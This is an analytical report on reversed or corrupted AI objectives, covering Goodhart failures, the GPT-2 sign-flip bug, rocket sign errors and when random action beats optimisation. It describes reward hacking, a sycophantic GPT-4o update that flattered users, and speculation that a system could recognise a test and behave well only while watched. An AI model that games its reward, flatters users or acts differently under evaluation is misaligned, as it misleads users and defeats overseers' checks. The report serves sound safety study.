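# When injecting randomness into a bad policy is the safest available action

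## What it means for a policy to work against its goal

Many AI systems choose their actions to increase a number, such as the score in a game or, for a language model late in training, often the rating a second network gives each answer. Designers choose the number to represent what they want, but a sign error, a faulty sensor or an attacker can make it represent something else. The system may then competently pursue outcomes its designers want to avoid. In that case, a more capable system does more damage, and one that acted at random might do less. Whether operators should ever prefer random actions depends on how the number went wrong and what else they could do about it.

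### Ten actions and a backwards score

Suppose a system must take one of ten actions, worth 1 to 10 points to its designers. These points are the true reward, which the system can't observe. It instead receives a proxy reward that ranks the actions in exactly the reverse order, so the action worth 10 scores 1, the action worth 9 scores 2, and the action worth 1 scores 10.

A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions, possibly by assigning them probabilities. A policy that maximises the proxy takes the worst action and earns 1 point of true reward, one that picks uniformly at random earns 5.5 on average, and one that minimises the proxy earns 10. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, define regret as how much less true reward a policy collects than the best policy would if it knew which environment it was in. The three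 policies above have regrets of 9, 4.5 and 0.

Real systems seldom start from a uniform choice. They start from a base distribution, a reference spread of actions such as human demonstrations or the outputs of a model before tuning. Developers who tune language models on human judgements usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from that reference. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's own choices, of the logarithm of how much likelier the policy makes each choice than the reference does.) Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the policy that results:

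π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/λ) / Z

Here π₀(a) is the base probability of action a, r(a) its proxy reward, λ the strength of the penalty, and Z the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With all ten actions equally likely at the start, the backwards proxy gives these results:

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the proxy | 10 | 1 | 9 |
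| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 9.42 | 1.58 | 8.42 |
| KL penalty, λ = 10 | 6.31 | 4.69 | 5.31 |
| Uniform random choice | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Minimise the proxy | 1 | 10 | 0 |

When the proxy is reversed, a stronger penalty raises the average true reward towards 5.5 but never above it, because any optimisation the penalty still allows lowers the true reward.

The base distribution also sets the threshold below which a policy counts as working against its goal. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as optimising a reasonable proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy would have earned. This report applies the same threshold to any proxy, reasonable or not. The threshold depends on the base, so a policy that averages 6 does well compared with a uniform draw but badly compared with a team of experts who average 8.

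### Noisy, rotten at the top, reversed, or captured

Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", covers several different failures. The ten actions show why we need to distinguish them. In the table below, the noisy proxy swaps neighbouring actions, ranking 9 above 10, 7 above 8, and so on. The second proxy ranks nine actions correctly but puts the worst one on top. The third is the backwards proxy again. In the last row, an attacker who knows which rule the system will apply writes the whole ranking. The entries are average true rewards.

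| State of the proxy | Maximise it | Draw from its top five | Draw from all ten | Minimise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 9 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Good on average, bad at the top | 1 | 7 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Fully reversed | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Set by an attacker | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | 1 |

Each way of choosing wins exactly one row. (The second column is a small quantilizer, a kind of agent that Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), and a later section takes it up.)

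Noise in the proxy is the mildest problem. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call its effect regressional. Selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky errors, so the true reward is lower than the proxy suggests, but still higher than it would be without selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, quantify this. If the goal and the error are normally distributed, with variances a and b and covariance c, and a is greater than b, then the expected goal among options whose proxy exceeds a high threshold m is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). When the error is independent of the goal and has half its variance, each extra point of proxy raises the expected goal by about two thirds of a point, so randomising would lose value.

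A proxy that is accurate on average can still fail in the situations an optimiser steers towards. This kind of failure is usually called *extremal*, and Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for. Laidlaw and colleagues study a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars help regulate many human drivers. Average speed tracks commuting time well when all the cars drive as humans ordinarily do. When the automated cars optimise for average speed, it no longer tracks commuting time, and commutes get worse than under the base policy. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each trained agent and found reward hacking even where the correlation was strongly positive.

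How strong would it have to be? Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, let an adversary pick the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. They prove that a policy's gain over the base is at least

r·p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²)

where p is the policy's average proxy reward, counted in standard deviations above the base average, and χ² measures how far its choices depart from the base distribution. The gain comes out in standard deviations of true reward. For a maximiser facing ten equally likely actions, p is 1.57 and χ² is 9, so the guarantee turns positive only when r exceeds about 0.85. The second proxy in the table has a correlation of 0.45. At that level the bound permits a fall of 4.5 points below the base average, and 4.5 points is exactly what the maximiser loses.

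The more options there are to choose from, the more closely the measure used to pick the best one must correlate with the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) considers errors with thick tails, meaning that huge errors are far more common than a bell curve would allow. Its rule of thumb is that selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/r² − 1), where r is the correlation, can backfire. At a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping roughly the top half, and at 0.99, the top 14%. Safely selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

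Overoptimisation, where raising a proxy reward past some point lowers the true reward, can also occur when the proxy's errors have thin tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports thin-tailed scores in the reward models it examined, which are networks trained on human judgements to produce a proxy reward. It also proves that thin-tailed errors cause no overoptimisation if they are independent of the true reward. Yet earlier experiments had found overoptimisation in such models. The paper attributes this to errors that are not independent of the true reward, since the features that earn an answer an undeserved score may also make it worse.

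A fully reversed reward does harm from the first step of optimisation, whereas a proxy that fails only at its highest scores helps for a while. Laidlaw and colleagues note that maximising the negative of the true reward is arguably not reward hacking, since nobody would have called it a proxy. None of Manheim and Garrabrant's four categories (the other two are causal and adversarial) describes a measure that pointed the wrong way from the start. Reversal does happen by accident, as it did at OpenAI when a coding error flipped a sign, and the system may be unable to detect it. Everitt and colleagues prove that if any kind of corruption is possible, every environment has a counterpart in which both the true reward and the corruption are reversed, so the agent observes the same rewards in both, just as the ten proxy scores look identical whether they are right or reversed.

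Optimising a proxy that at first serves the goal can also end up working against it. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors coincide with low true reward, and the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum as optimisation increases. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that an outcome this severe is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation, and that developers should limit how hard they optimise because nobody can locate the turning point in advance. The argument for a limit is firmer than the claim about the default, because the mathematics allows both harmless and ruinous outcomes, depending on the tails of the error distribution and how the error relates to the goal, and nobody has established either for general-purpose systems.

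In adversarial capture, an attacker gains influence over the system's policy, its reward or the people who monitor it, and can adapt to whatever those people do. The attacker in the table has full control of the ranking, but an attacker can succeed with less. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, a regulator selects on a measure equal to its own goal plus some unrelated quantity X. The attacker moves first and favours options where X and the attacker's own goal are both high. When the regulator then picks high-scoring options, it picks ones with high X and so unknowingly serves the attacker's goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not consider manipulation by the model itself, because the models of the time were too weak to attempt it, and warned that its measured trends might break down once models could.

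### Uniform draws, trusted draws and calculated mixtures

"Acting at random" can mean three things, and they are not equally safe.

A uniform draw needs no information, so the attacker in the last row could not affect it. But its expected score is only the average over all the actions. If the worst of the ten scored minus 1,000 instead of 1 point, that average would drop from 5.5 to minus 94.6. The result also depends on whether the agent randomizes over actions or states. Everitt and colleagues describe a system in which one action leads to a state correctly valued at almost 1, while all the others lead to a corrupt state that appears to be worth 1 but is worth nothing. Two standard ways of adding randomness are ε-greedy, which usually takes the top-scoring action and occasionally a uniformly random one, and soft-max, which gives higher-scoring actions higher probabilities. Both leave the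 agent in the corrupt state nearly all the time, because most actions lead there. An agent that instead chooses evenly between the two *states* cuts the regret to about half.

Draws from a trusted base distribution carry information that the proxy lacks. If experienced operators choose evenly among the five best actions, copying them averages 8 points, and the action worth minus 1,000 never comes up. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues more generally that typical outputs avoid the extremal failure, while hard optimisation moves away from them. Liu and colleagues' bound likewise covers only policies that stay where the base policy goes, and outside that region the true reward can be arbitrarily bad. This protection comes entirely from the people or the model behind the base distribution, so copying demonstrations written by an attacker is no safer than following the proxy.

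A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities for choosing among actions, calculated against an opponent. Suppose the designers know the true rewards, and an attacker who knows the system's probabilities, but not which action it will draw, can reduce any one action's reward to zero. Always taking the best action then earns nothing. Choosing uniformly at random averages 4.5, because the attacker targets the action worth 10. The best mixed strategy guarantees an average of 6.3. It uses only the top four actions, with probabilities of about 21%, 23%, 26% and 30%. The best action is the least likely of the four, so that the attacker gains equally from targeting any of them. Security agencies use mixed strategies of this kind to schedule patrols.

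Randomising helps only because the opponent can't predict the random choice. Everitt and colleagues compare it to shuffling a list before running Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on most lists but very slow on a few. Shuffling protects against someone who deliberately supplies the slow lists. They add that randomising would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were distributed at random.

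### The alternatives to randomising

Operators who suspect that their system's objective is wrong can reverse it instead of randomizing. In the ten-action case, reversal earns the maximum of 10 if the proxy is exactly backwards and 1 if it is right. In the second row of the table, where only the proxy's top choice is bad, reversal earns 2.

People who can observe the true reward can test the objective and repair it. One accurate measurement is sometimes enough. The action with proxy score 6 is worth 6 if the proxy is right and 5 if it is reversed, so trying it once shows which is the case. Everitt and colleagues show when an agent can learn the true reward despite corruption. Their result requires that each state can be judged either from a state known to be clean or, when at most q states are corrupt, from more than 2q states, so that a majority vote gives the right answer. *Repairing Reward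 Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that optimising its repaired reward produces a policy no worse than the reference policy.

They can instead hand control to someone or something they trust, or stop. Gans notes that deployed language-model systems already score each answer and then show it, refuse, generate another, or send it to a human reviewer. The value of stopping depends on what happens when the system does nothing. A chatbot that refuses leaves its user without an answer, while a flight controller that switches off in the air may cause a crash.

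"Safest available" always means safest compared with the options on this list. A uniform draw, worth 5.5 on average, is better than a reversed maximiser that scores 1 but worse than a shutdown worth 6. The draw also has a one-in-ten chance of picking the same action the reversed maximiser would have taken.

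## Recorded cases of reversed objectives

OpenAI trained a reversed maximiser by accident in 2019. Its researchers were tuning GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from novels in a cheerful way. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes the project. Workers hired through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and training pushed GPT-2 towards continuations with high predicted scores. The workers were instructed to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive.

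OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug, introduced when someone reorganised the code, that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The paper proposes a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on an assembly line can pull to stop production, so that any labeler could have halted the run.

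That proposal implies that labelers were reading the model's output during training. In one of the project's set-ups, the researchers also used the labelers' choices to retrain the reward model 19 times during a run. If the faulty run worked this way, honest ratings made the output worse, because the better the reward model recognised explicit text, the more accurately the reversed training could steer the model towards it.

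### Working out the signs

The published description of the bug leaves a puzzle. Training was meant to maximise the average of

R = r − β · log(π/ρ)

where r is the reward model's score for a continuation, π the probability that the model in training gives it, ρ the probability that the original model gives it, and β the strength of the KL penalty, which is the second term. Flipping both signs gives −r + β · log(π/ρ), which favours low scores but also *pays* the model to drift away from ordinary prose. The four possible combinations should lead to different kinds of text:

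| Sign of the reward | Sign of the KL term | What training favours | Likely text |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | − | High scores, close to the original model | Fluent and cheerful (as intended) |
| − | − | Low scores, close to the original model | Fluent and offensive |
| + | + | High scores, far from the original model | Gibberish |
| − | + | Low scores, far from the original model | Gibberish |

Only the second row fits what happened. Even when the reward had the correct sign, removing the penalty was enough to produce strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Rewarding drift from the original model would have been worse. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the continuations were 24 tokens long. At each step, at least one token has a probability of 1 in 50,257 or less. A model that always picked the least likely token would therefore reach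 a KL divergence of at least 24 × ln 50,257, or about 260 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), compared with a target of 10 nats for the published sentiment models.

The most likely explanation is that the penalty changed sign twice and the reward only once. Suppose the bug turned the penalty into a bonus, giving r + β · log(π/ρ), and the code then negated the total, giving −r − β · log(π/ρ). The penalty would work normally again, but the reward would be reversed. This is inferred from the output, but it also explains the paper's remark that flipping the reward "would usually produce incoherent text". Negating r alone would have left the penalty intact and the text fluent, while negating all of R would produce gibberish unless a second flip restored the penalty. Jai and Writer give the same explanation in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of an animated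 video, but call it only plausible because OpenAI never revealed the exact details.

The working penalty kept the text readable but did little to limit the harm. A model that writes only the worst 1 in 22,000 of its original outputs has a divergence of about 10 nats from the original model. If the faulty run had the same divergence target as the published ones, every continuation it wrote could have been one that the original model would almost never have produced.

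Random tokens would have been useless but inoffensive. The untuned GPT-2 would have been a better fallback, since it wrote ordinary fiction. After a passage in which three people walk up to a police counter, one of its continuations began "May we speak to the police officer, sir?" Its output was not always inoffensive, and it completed a remark about a character's clothes with "old-fashioned, sexy little dress". The researchers had scaled the reward so that the untuned model averaged 0, and the reversed training pushed the score below that. Labelers preferred the correctly tuned model to the untuned one in 88% of comparisons, so reverting would have given up most of what the project was meant to achieve.

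Stopping was better than either following the bad policy or adding randomness to it, because nobody was relying on the output and the team could correct the code and start again. One commenter on the video script described the actual harm as "some annoyed content moderators".

### A penalty turned into a reward on purpose

People can reverse an objective deliberately. In 2021 a Swiss government laboratory invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, to talk about how others might misuse its technology. The company's researchers decided to try misusing it themselves. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, and Ekins reproduces the paper in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

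The company's software proposes new molecules, normally rewarding predicted activity against a disease target and penalising predicted toxicity. The researchers turned the toxicity penalty into a reward and kept the reward for activity. In less than six hours the program generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules predicted to be more toxic than the publicly known agents. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* adds that the team ran the program overnight on a 2015 Mac. The toxicity figures are a model's estimates, and the paper describes the work as a computational proof of concept.

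A reversed objective is most dangerous when the rest of the system still works, as it did at OpenAI and Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. Only part of the objective changed sign in each case. GPT-2 was still penalized for unnatural text, and the molecule generator still used what it had learned from a database of mostly drug-like compounds.

Without the toxicity reward, the generator would mostly have proposed compounds resembling its training data, which would have been far safer. But an attacker who reverses an objective wants the result and has no reason to accept a randomised version. Nothing in the software stopped the run. The researchers withheld details from their paper, and the journal's editor and reviewers cut more. To prevent misuse, Ekins recommends measures including waiting lists, access through a controlled interface and keeping a human in the loop, all of which restrict who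 can change the objective or see the output.

### Rockets that steered the wrong way

A rocket's steering system measures how far the vehicle has strayed and commands a correction in the opposite direction. If one sign in that loop is wrong, every correction makes the error bigger.

Inverted steering commands destroyed a European Vega rocket in November 2020. The first three stages worked, but the rocket went off course after the fourth stage ignited, eight minutes after liftoff. According to the independent inquiry's findings in ESA's *Loss of Vega flight VV17* (2020), a misleading assembly procedure had led workers to cross the electrical connections to the actuators that swivel the engine. The checks between assembly and final acceptance missed the mistake because the requirements and the prescribed checks were inconsistent. A Spanish Earth-observation satellite and a French research satellite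 were lost with the rocket.

The Russian Proton-M rocket that crashed in July 2013 had correct commands but reversed measurements. Interfax's *Incorrect installation of angular rate sensors behind July 2 Proton-M crash* (2013) reports the official commission's finding that workers had wrongly installed three sensors that measure how fast the rocket turns about its yaw axis, and that the existing ground checks could not have revealed this. *Russia's Proton crashes with a trio of navigation satellites* (Zak, 2013) explains that the sensors were upside down but worked electrically, so electrical tests found nothing wrong. Locating pins should have prevented the mistake, but a technician had forced the sensors into place without them, and three people signed the assembly log. Russia's Investigative Committee reached the same conclusion about the cause in 2015, according to Space Daily's *Upside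 Down Inverted Velocity Sensors Caused Proton M Failure in 2013* (2015).

The Proton carried three yaw sensors so that the flight computer could override a faulty one by majority vote. All three were upside down, so the majority reading was wrong. Everitt and colleagues' majority vote would fail in the same way if one mistake corrupted most of its sources.

A simple model suggests whether random commands would have helped. Suppose a rocket starts 1 degree off course, and its deviation grows by 20% each second if nothing corrects it. On top of this growth, a working controller removes half of the current deviation each second, while a reversed one adds half. A random controller pushes the rocket half a degree left or right each second, with equal probability.

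| Steering | Typical deviation after 10 seconds |
|---|---|
| Working controller | 0.03° |
| Engine held straight | 6.2° |
| Random pushes | 7.7° |
| Reversed controller | More than 200° |

(The figure for random pushes is the root-mean-square, an average that gives large deviations extra weight.)

Random steering is much better than reversed steering here, but it only delays the loss of the rocket. After 20 seconds, the typical deviation is 48 degrees. Random steering is also worse than leaving the engine alone, because pushes unrelated to the deviation add new errors. A rocket has to make the right correction repeatedly, and a random controller will almost never do that for long enough to reach orbit.

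Finding the reversed sign would have been more useful. In principle, a flight computer could give the rocket a small push in a known direction and check which way the sensors showed it turning. In both accidents, the measured response would have been the opposite of what was expected.

Stopping the engines wasn't a safe alternative for the Proton. Its yaw steering reached the limit of its travel 7.7 seconds after liftoff, and the onboard system declared the vehicle lost at 12.7 seconds. But the design blocks engine shutdown for the first 42 seconds so that a failing rocket will clear the launch complex. The engines kept firing until the rocket hit the ground after about 33 seconds, a little over a kilometre from the pad, without hurting anyone.

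### Solar panels that faced away from the Sun

A more recent sign error, on NASA's Lunar Trailblazer, is a better case for random action. The spacecraft, which was meant to map water on the Moon, launched on 26 February 2025 and lost contact the next day. NASA's *LTB Anomaly Review Board DPMC Briefing* (2025) records that its solar panels had pointed away from the Sun, leaving it cold, short of power and unable to control its orientation. According to the review panel's report, which NPR (2026) obtained through a freedom-of-information request, the software that should have turned the panels towards the Sun turned them exactly 180 degrees away, and "many erroneous on-board fault management actions" contributed to the loss of the $72 million mission.

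A solar panel pointing directly away from the Sun collects no power. A flat, one-sided panel pointing in random directions faces away half of the time and catches the light at varying angles the other half, so on average it collects a quarter of the power of a panel aimed straight at the Sun. That might or might not have been enough to keep Trailblazer operating.

The randomness would have to continue, though, because a spacecraft that picked one random direction and stayed there would have an even chance of collecting no direct sunlight. A slow tumble is safer because batteries can store power from the sunny moments for use in the dark ones. A rocket has no equivalent, since correct steering at one moment can't be stored for use at another.

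Trailblazer ended up in a slow spin. NASA reported from its modeling that the solar panels might receive more sunlight as the spacecraft drifted beyond the Moon, perhaps enough to charge the batteries and turn on the radio. Teams around the world listened for months and heard nothing. By then the batteries had long been flat, so this result is weak evidence of what tumbling from the first day would have achieved.

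Fixing the pointing error would have been best, and the onboard fault-management software was supposed to do that. Moon Monday's *NASA falters in communications yet again with Lunar Trailblazer failure* reports that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, hadn't properly tested the pointing software before launch, and that other software faults then prevented the onboard computer from correcting the error.

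### Two faults that were not reversals

OpenAI has also published accounts of two reward problems in its chatbots, neither of which involved a flipped sign. Random behaviour would have been a poor remedy for either.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

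The new signal was informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it favoured agreeable answers too much. Reversing it would have trained the model to give answers that people disliked, and random text would have been useless. Restoring the previous version of GPT-4o was a much better option. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

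The second fault lasted longer. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1's launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

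The habit also spread to responses in which nobody had chosen that personality. Rewarded answers contained creatures, and some of the models' answers became training examples for later models, which made creatures even more common. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, telling the model to suppress the goblins.

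The goblin case shows that a base distribution used as a fallback may already contain the fault. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. If a developer suspected the reward and sampled from a model trained on such data instead, the outputs would still mention goblins, and a KL penalty towards that model would help to preserve the habit. The untuned GPT-2 was a safe fallback in 2019 because it predated the faulty training.

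### Would testing catch a catastrophic sign error?

The 2019 bug set off a long argument in online forums about AI risk. Some participants feared that the same mistake in a far more capable system could be worse than human extinction. A powerful system with an arbitrary goal might be indifferent to people, but one that had learned in detail what people value and then maximised the opposite would have a reason to keep them alive and make them suffer.

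Others replied that this would require a system that had an accurate account of human values and could act on it, with a single error in the sign. They also expected developers to notice early, because a model rewarded for the opposite of what they want should start misbehaving while it is still weak. The developers would then switch it off, much as OpenAI abandoned its faulty model. One participant put the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million for a system that learns from scratch on a negated objective. Another first estimated around one in 3,000, then lowered it to about one in 30,000.

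None of these numbers is based on a count. The OpenAI bug became known because the company published it, and the rocket failures because they were public and expensive. The participant who gave the lowest figure had accidentally flipped signs many times, and the systems had failed to learn. Developers fix mistakes like that without publicizing them. Nobody knows how many training runs or launches have contained a reversed sign, or what share of those reversals did harm. The cases therefore don't provide the probability of reversal needed for the break-even calculation in the next section. They give even less information about smaller sign errors in ordinary training, such as individual comparisons in which the wrong answer is marked as better.

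The recorded cases are more informative about testing. The Vega and the Proton both passed their checks with a reversed sign because none of the checks compared a command with the direction the vehicle moved. A reversed chatbot should be much easier to spot, since anyone who read a few of its answers would notice. But someone has to read them in time, and at OpenAI nobody who could stop the run was awake. Participants in the debate pointed out that expensive hardware gives companies a reason to train around the clock. They also worried about errors introduced after release, when the pre-release tests are over. For example, a programmer might reverse the meaning of a database setting, and a system still learning from its users would begin to work against them.

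The claim that a reversed system would start out weak is less convincing if the system has not learned everything from the faulty reward. GPT-2 had already learned to write before the reversed training began, so its output was fluent and offensive instead of meaningless. Reward training that starts from a much more capable model would reverse the goals of a system that already had its abilities. Some participants feared that such a system could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Others answered that deception takes time to learn and that a sign error would be obvious before then, but this also assumes that the system acquires its skills after the error appears.

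Participants also proposed choosing an objective whose exact opposite would be no worse than death. OpenAI's labelling instructions show why this is difficult. Because labelers were told to reject explicit text, the reward model learned to score it lowest, and the flipped sign then trained the language model to produce it. Omitting the instruction would have made a reversed model less likely to produce explicit text, but it would also have made a correctly trained model less likely to avoid it.

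## Theory: when a random choice beats a possibly reversed objective

Operators who think their system's objective might be reversed can have the system maximise it anyway, minimise it instead, or act at random. The best option on average depends on how likely a reversal is, and on how much harm maximising a reversed objective would do compared with the benefit of maximising a correct one.

### The break-even rule

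The following rule is this report's own calculation. Measure every outcome from the average result of a random draw, so that the draw is worth 0. Let p be the probability that the objective has the right sign, G the gain from optimising the right objective, and L the loss from optimising the reversed one. Optimising the objective as it stands is worth, on average,

pG − (1 − p)L

Reversing it gains G if the sign was wrong and loses L if the sign was right, which comes to

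(1 − p)G − pL

The draw is the best of the three when both expressions are negative, which happens when

G/(G + L) < p < L/(G + L)

This condition can hold only if L is greater than G. With G = 1 and L = 9, the random choice does better than both alternatives for any p between 0.1 and 0.9. At p = 0.5, optimising the objective and reversing it each lose 4 points on average.

In the earlier example of ten actions worth 1 to 10, the average of 5.5 is halfway between the best and worst actions. G and L are both 4.5, so the draw never beats both alternatives. It can do so only when the average is closer to the value of the best action than to that of the worst. This happens when most actions are tolerable and a few are terrible. If the worst action is worth −1,000 instead of 1, G becomes 104.6 and L becomes 905.4, and the draw beats both alternatives for p between about 0.10 and 0.90.

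Operators don't need to know p exactly, only whether it falls inside the range. The range widens quickly as the possible loss grows. If L is 99 times G, they should let the system optimise only if they are more than 99% sure the sign is correct. One participant in the forum debate about sign errors put the chance of catastrophe at about one in 30,000. Anyone who took that figure as the probability of a reversal should still prefer the draw if a reversed system would do more than about 30,000 times as much harm as a correct one would do good.

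### Why some single action does at least as well

A lottery over several options is worth the weighted average of their values, which can't exceed the highest of those values. So if the operators' beliefs are fixed and no opponent is trying to predict the choice, some single option is at least as good as any lottery.

With G = 1, L = 9 and p = 0.5, a system that optimises half the time and acts at random the other half averages −2. That is better than the −4 from always optimising but worse than the 0 from always acting at random. Each equal increase in the share of random actions helps by the same amount, so if adding some randomness to a policy is worthwhile, acting entirely at random is better still.

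The same argument applies to a uniform draw, because it is also a lottery, over individual actions. The table uses the ten actions again, with the worst one worth −1,000. The ranking is equally likely to be right or exactly backwards.

| Choice | Ranking right | Ranking reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the top-ranked action | 10 | −1,000 | −495 |
| Take the bottom-ranked action | −1,000 | 10 | −495 |
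| Draw from all ten | −94.6 | −94.6 | −94.6 |
| Stop (worth 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the action with proxy score 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

The draw beats both optimising and reversing by 400 points, but it still has a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Taking an action from the middle of the ranking avoids that risk, because the middle stays in the middle when the ranking is reversed. This works only if reversal is the only possible error. If an attacker wrote the ranking, the action with a score of 6 could be the one worth −1,000.

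Random choice is useful here because it usually produces a harmless action without anyone having to work out which actions are harmless. It loses little when most actions are harmless and little else is known about them. But if the system can stop without doing harm, stopping gives the same benefit with no risk of drawing the worst action.

The argument fails against an opponent who can respond to the system's choice, because the value of an action then depends on how predictable the action is.

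### Testing the sign first

With G = 1, L = 9 and p = 0.5, an accurate test of the sign that caused no loss itself would raise the average result from 0 to 1, because the operators could then optimise in the right direction. The test could be a small trial of the objective itself. If the harm shrinks in proportion to the strength, a trial at 1% of full strength would gain 0.01 or lose 0.09, an average loss of 0.04.

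One favourable result from an unreliable test may not be enough to justify optimising. Suppose a test is right 75% of the time. One favourable result raises p from 0.5 to 0.75, which is still well below the break-even point, so the random draw remains the best choice. A second raises p to 0.9, which is the break-even point. A third raises it to 0.96, and optimising is then worth 0.64. This assumes that the tests fail independently, which the Proton rocket's three yaw sensors did not, because all three were installed upside down.

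Control engineers have a version of the problem in which the test and the task happen at the same time. Suppose that a deviation x changes according to

dx/dt = ax + bu

where u is the controller's command. The controller knows neither a, which determines how x grows or shrinks by itself, nor b, which determines how strongly the command acts on x. It doesn't even know the sign of b, which engineers call the control direction. Morse, a control theorist, conjectured in 1983 that no smooth adaptive controller could bring every such system to rest. Nussbaum's *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983) proved the conjecture false.

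A Nussbaum controller uses the command u = N(k)·x, where k is a running total of the squared deviation:

dk/dt = x²

N swings between positive and negative values, with each swing larger than the last, as in N(k) = k² cos k. While N has the wrong sign, x grows, which makes k grow faster, so N soon changes sign. Once N has the right sign and is large enough, x shrinks, k stops growing, and N stays where it is.

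Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, give a short proof that this works. Combining the equations above and integrating gives

x² = x₀² + 2a(k − k₀) + 2b · (the integral of N from k₀ to k)

where x₀ and k₀ are the starting values. Suppose k grew without limit. The average of N between k₀ and k would then swing to arbitrarily large positive and negative values. Whatever the sign of b, one of those swings would eventually make the right-hand side negative, which is impossible because the left-hand side is a square. So k must level off, and x goes to zero.

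The drawback is that the controller sometimes pushes the wrong way. *An extension of the Georgiou-Smith example* (2014) describes the simplest case, in which a is zero and the controller uses N = k² cos k. The deviation can be calculated from the equation for x². Suppose it starts at 1 and k starts at 0. If b is 1, the deviation peaks at 1.4 and then dies away. If b is −1, the controller at first pushes the right way and reduces the deviation to 0.26, but N changes sign before the deviation reaches zero, and the controller drives it up to 6.4 before bringing it back down.

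Other versions are much worse. Fu and Barmish (1986), in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, simulated a related controller that searches through a wider range of responses. From a starting value of 1, the output reached 300,000 before it settled. They also found that slight but persistent measurement noise can destabilise a Nussbaum controller, because the noise keeps adding to k, which keeps N swinging. Their alternative tries a finite list of controllers in turn, switching to the next when the output fails to shrink. It avoids the huge overshoots, but engineers must know limits on the system's parameters in advance.

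*Extremum Seeking Nonovershooting Control of Strict-Feedback Systems Under Unknown Control Direction* (2026) notes that Nussbaum controllers may overshoot repeatedly if their first guess at the direction is wrong. It favours extremum seeking, which adds a small oscillation to the command and uses the response to find which direction improves the result.

Testing is a good option if the system can survive a brief push the wrong way. In the earlier model of a rocket that starts 1 degree off course, a reversed controller multiplies the deviation by 1.7 each second, and a working one multiplies it by 0.7. If the controller ran reversed for one second and then switched to working, the deviation after ten seconds would be 0.07 degrees, compared with 7.7 degrees under random pushes.

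A Nussbaum controller can also work with a reversed sensor. Berger and colleagues' proof covers a controller that receives only a measurement y = cx, where c may be negative, because only the sign of the product bc matters. In principle, the same method could handle both the Vega's crossed connections and the Proton's upside-down sensors, although a real rocket has more variables and can swivel its engines only through a limited angle. The method works because an upside-down sensor still reads zero when there is nothing to correct and gives a larger reading when the error grows.

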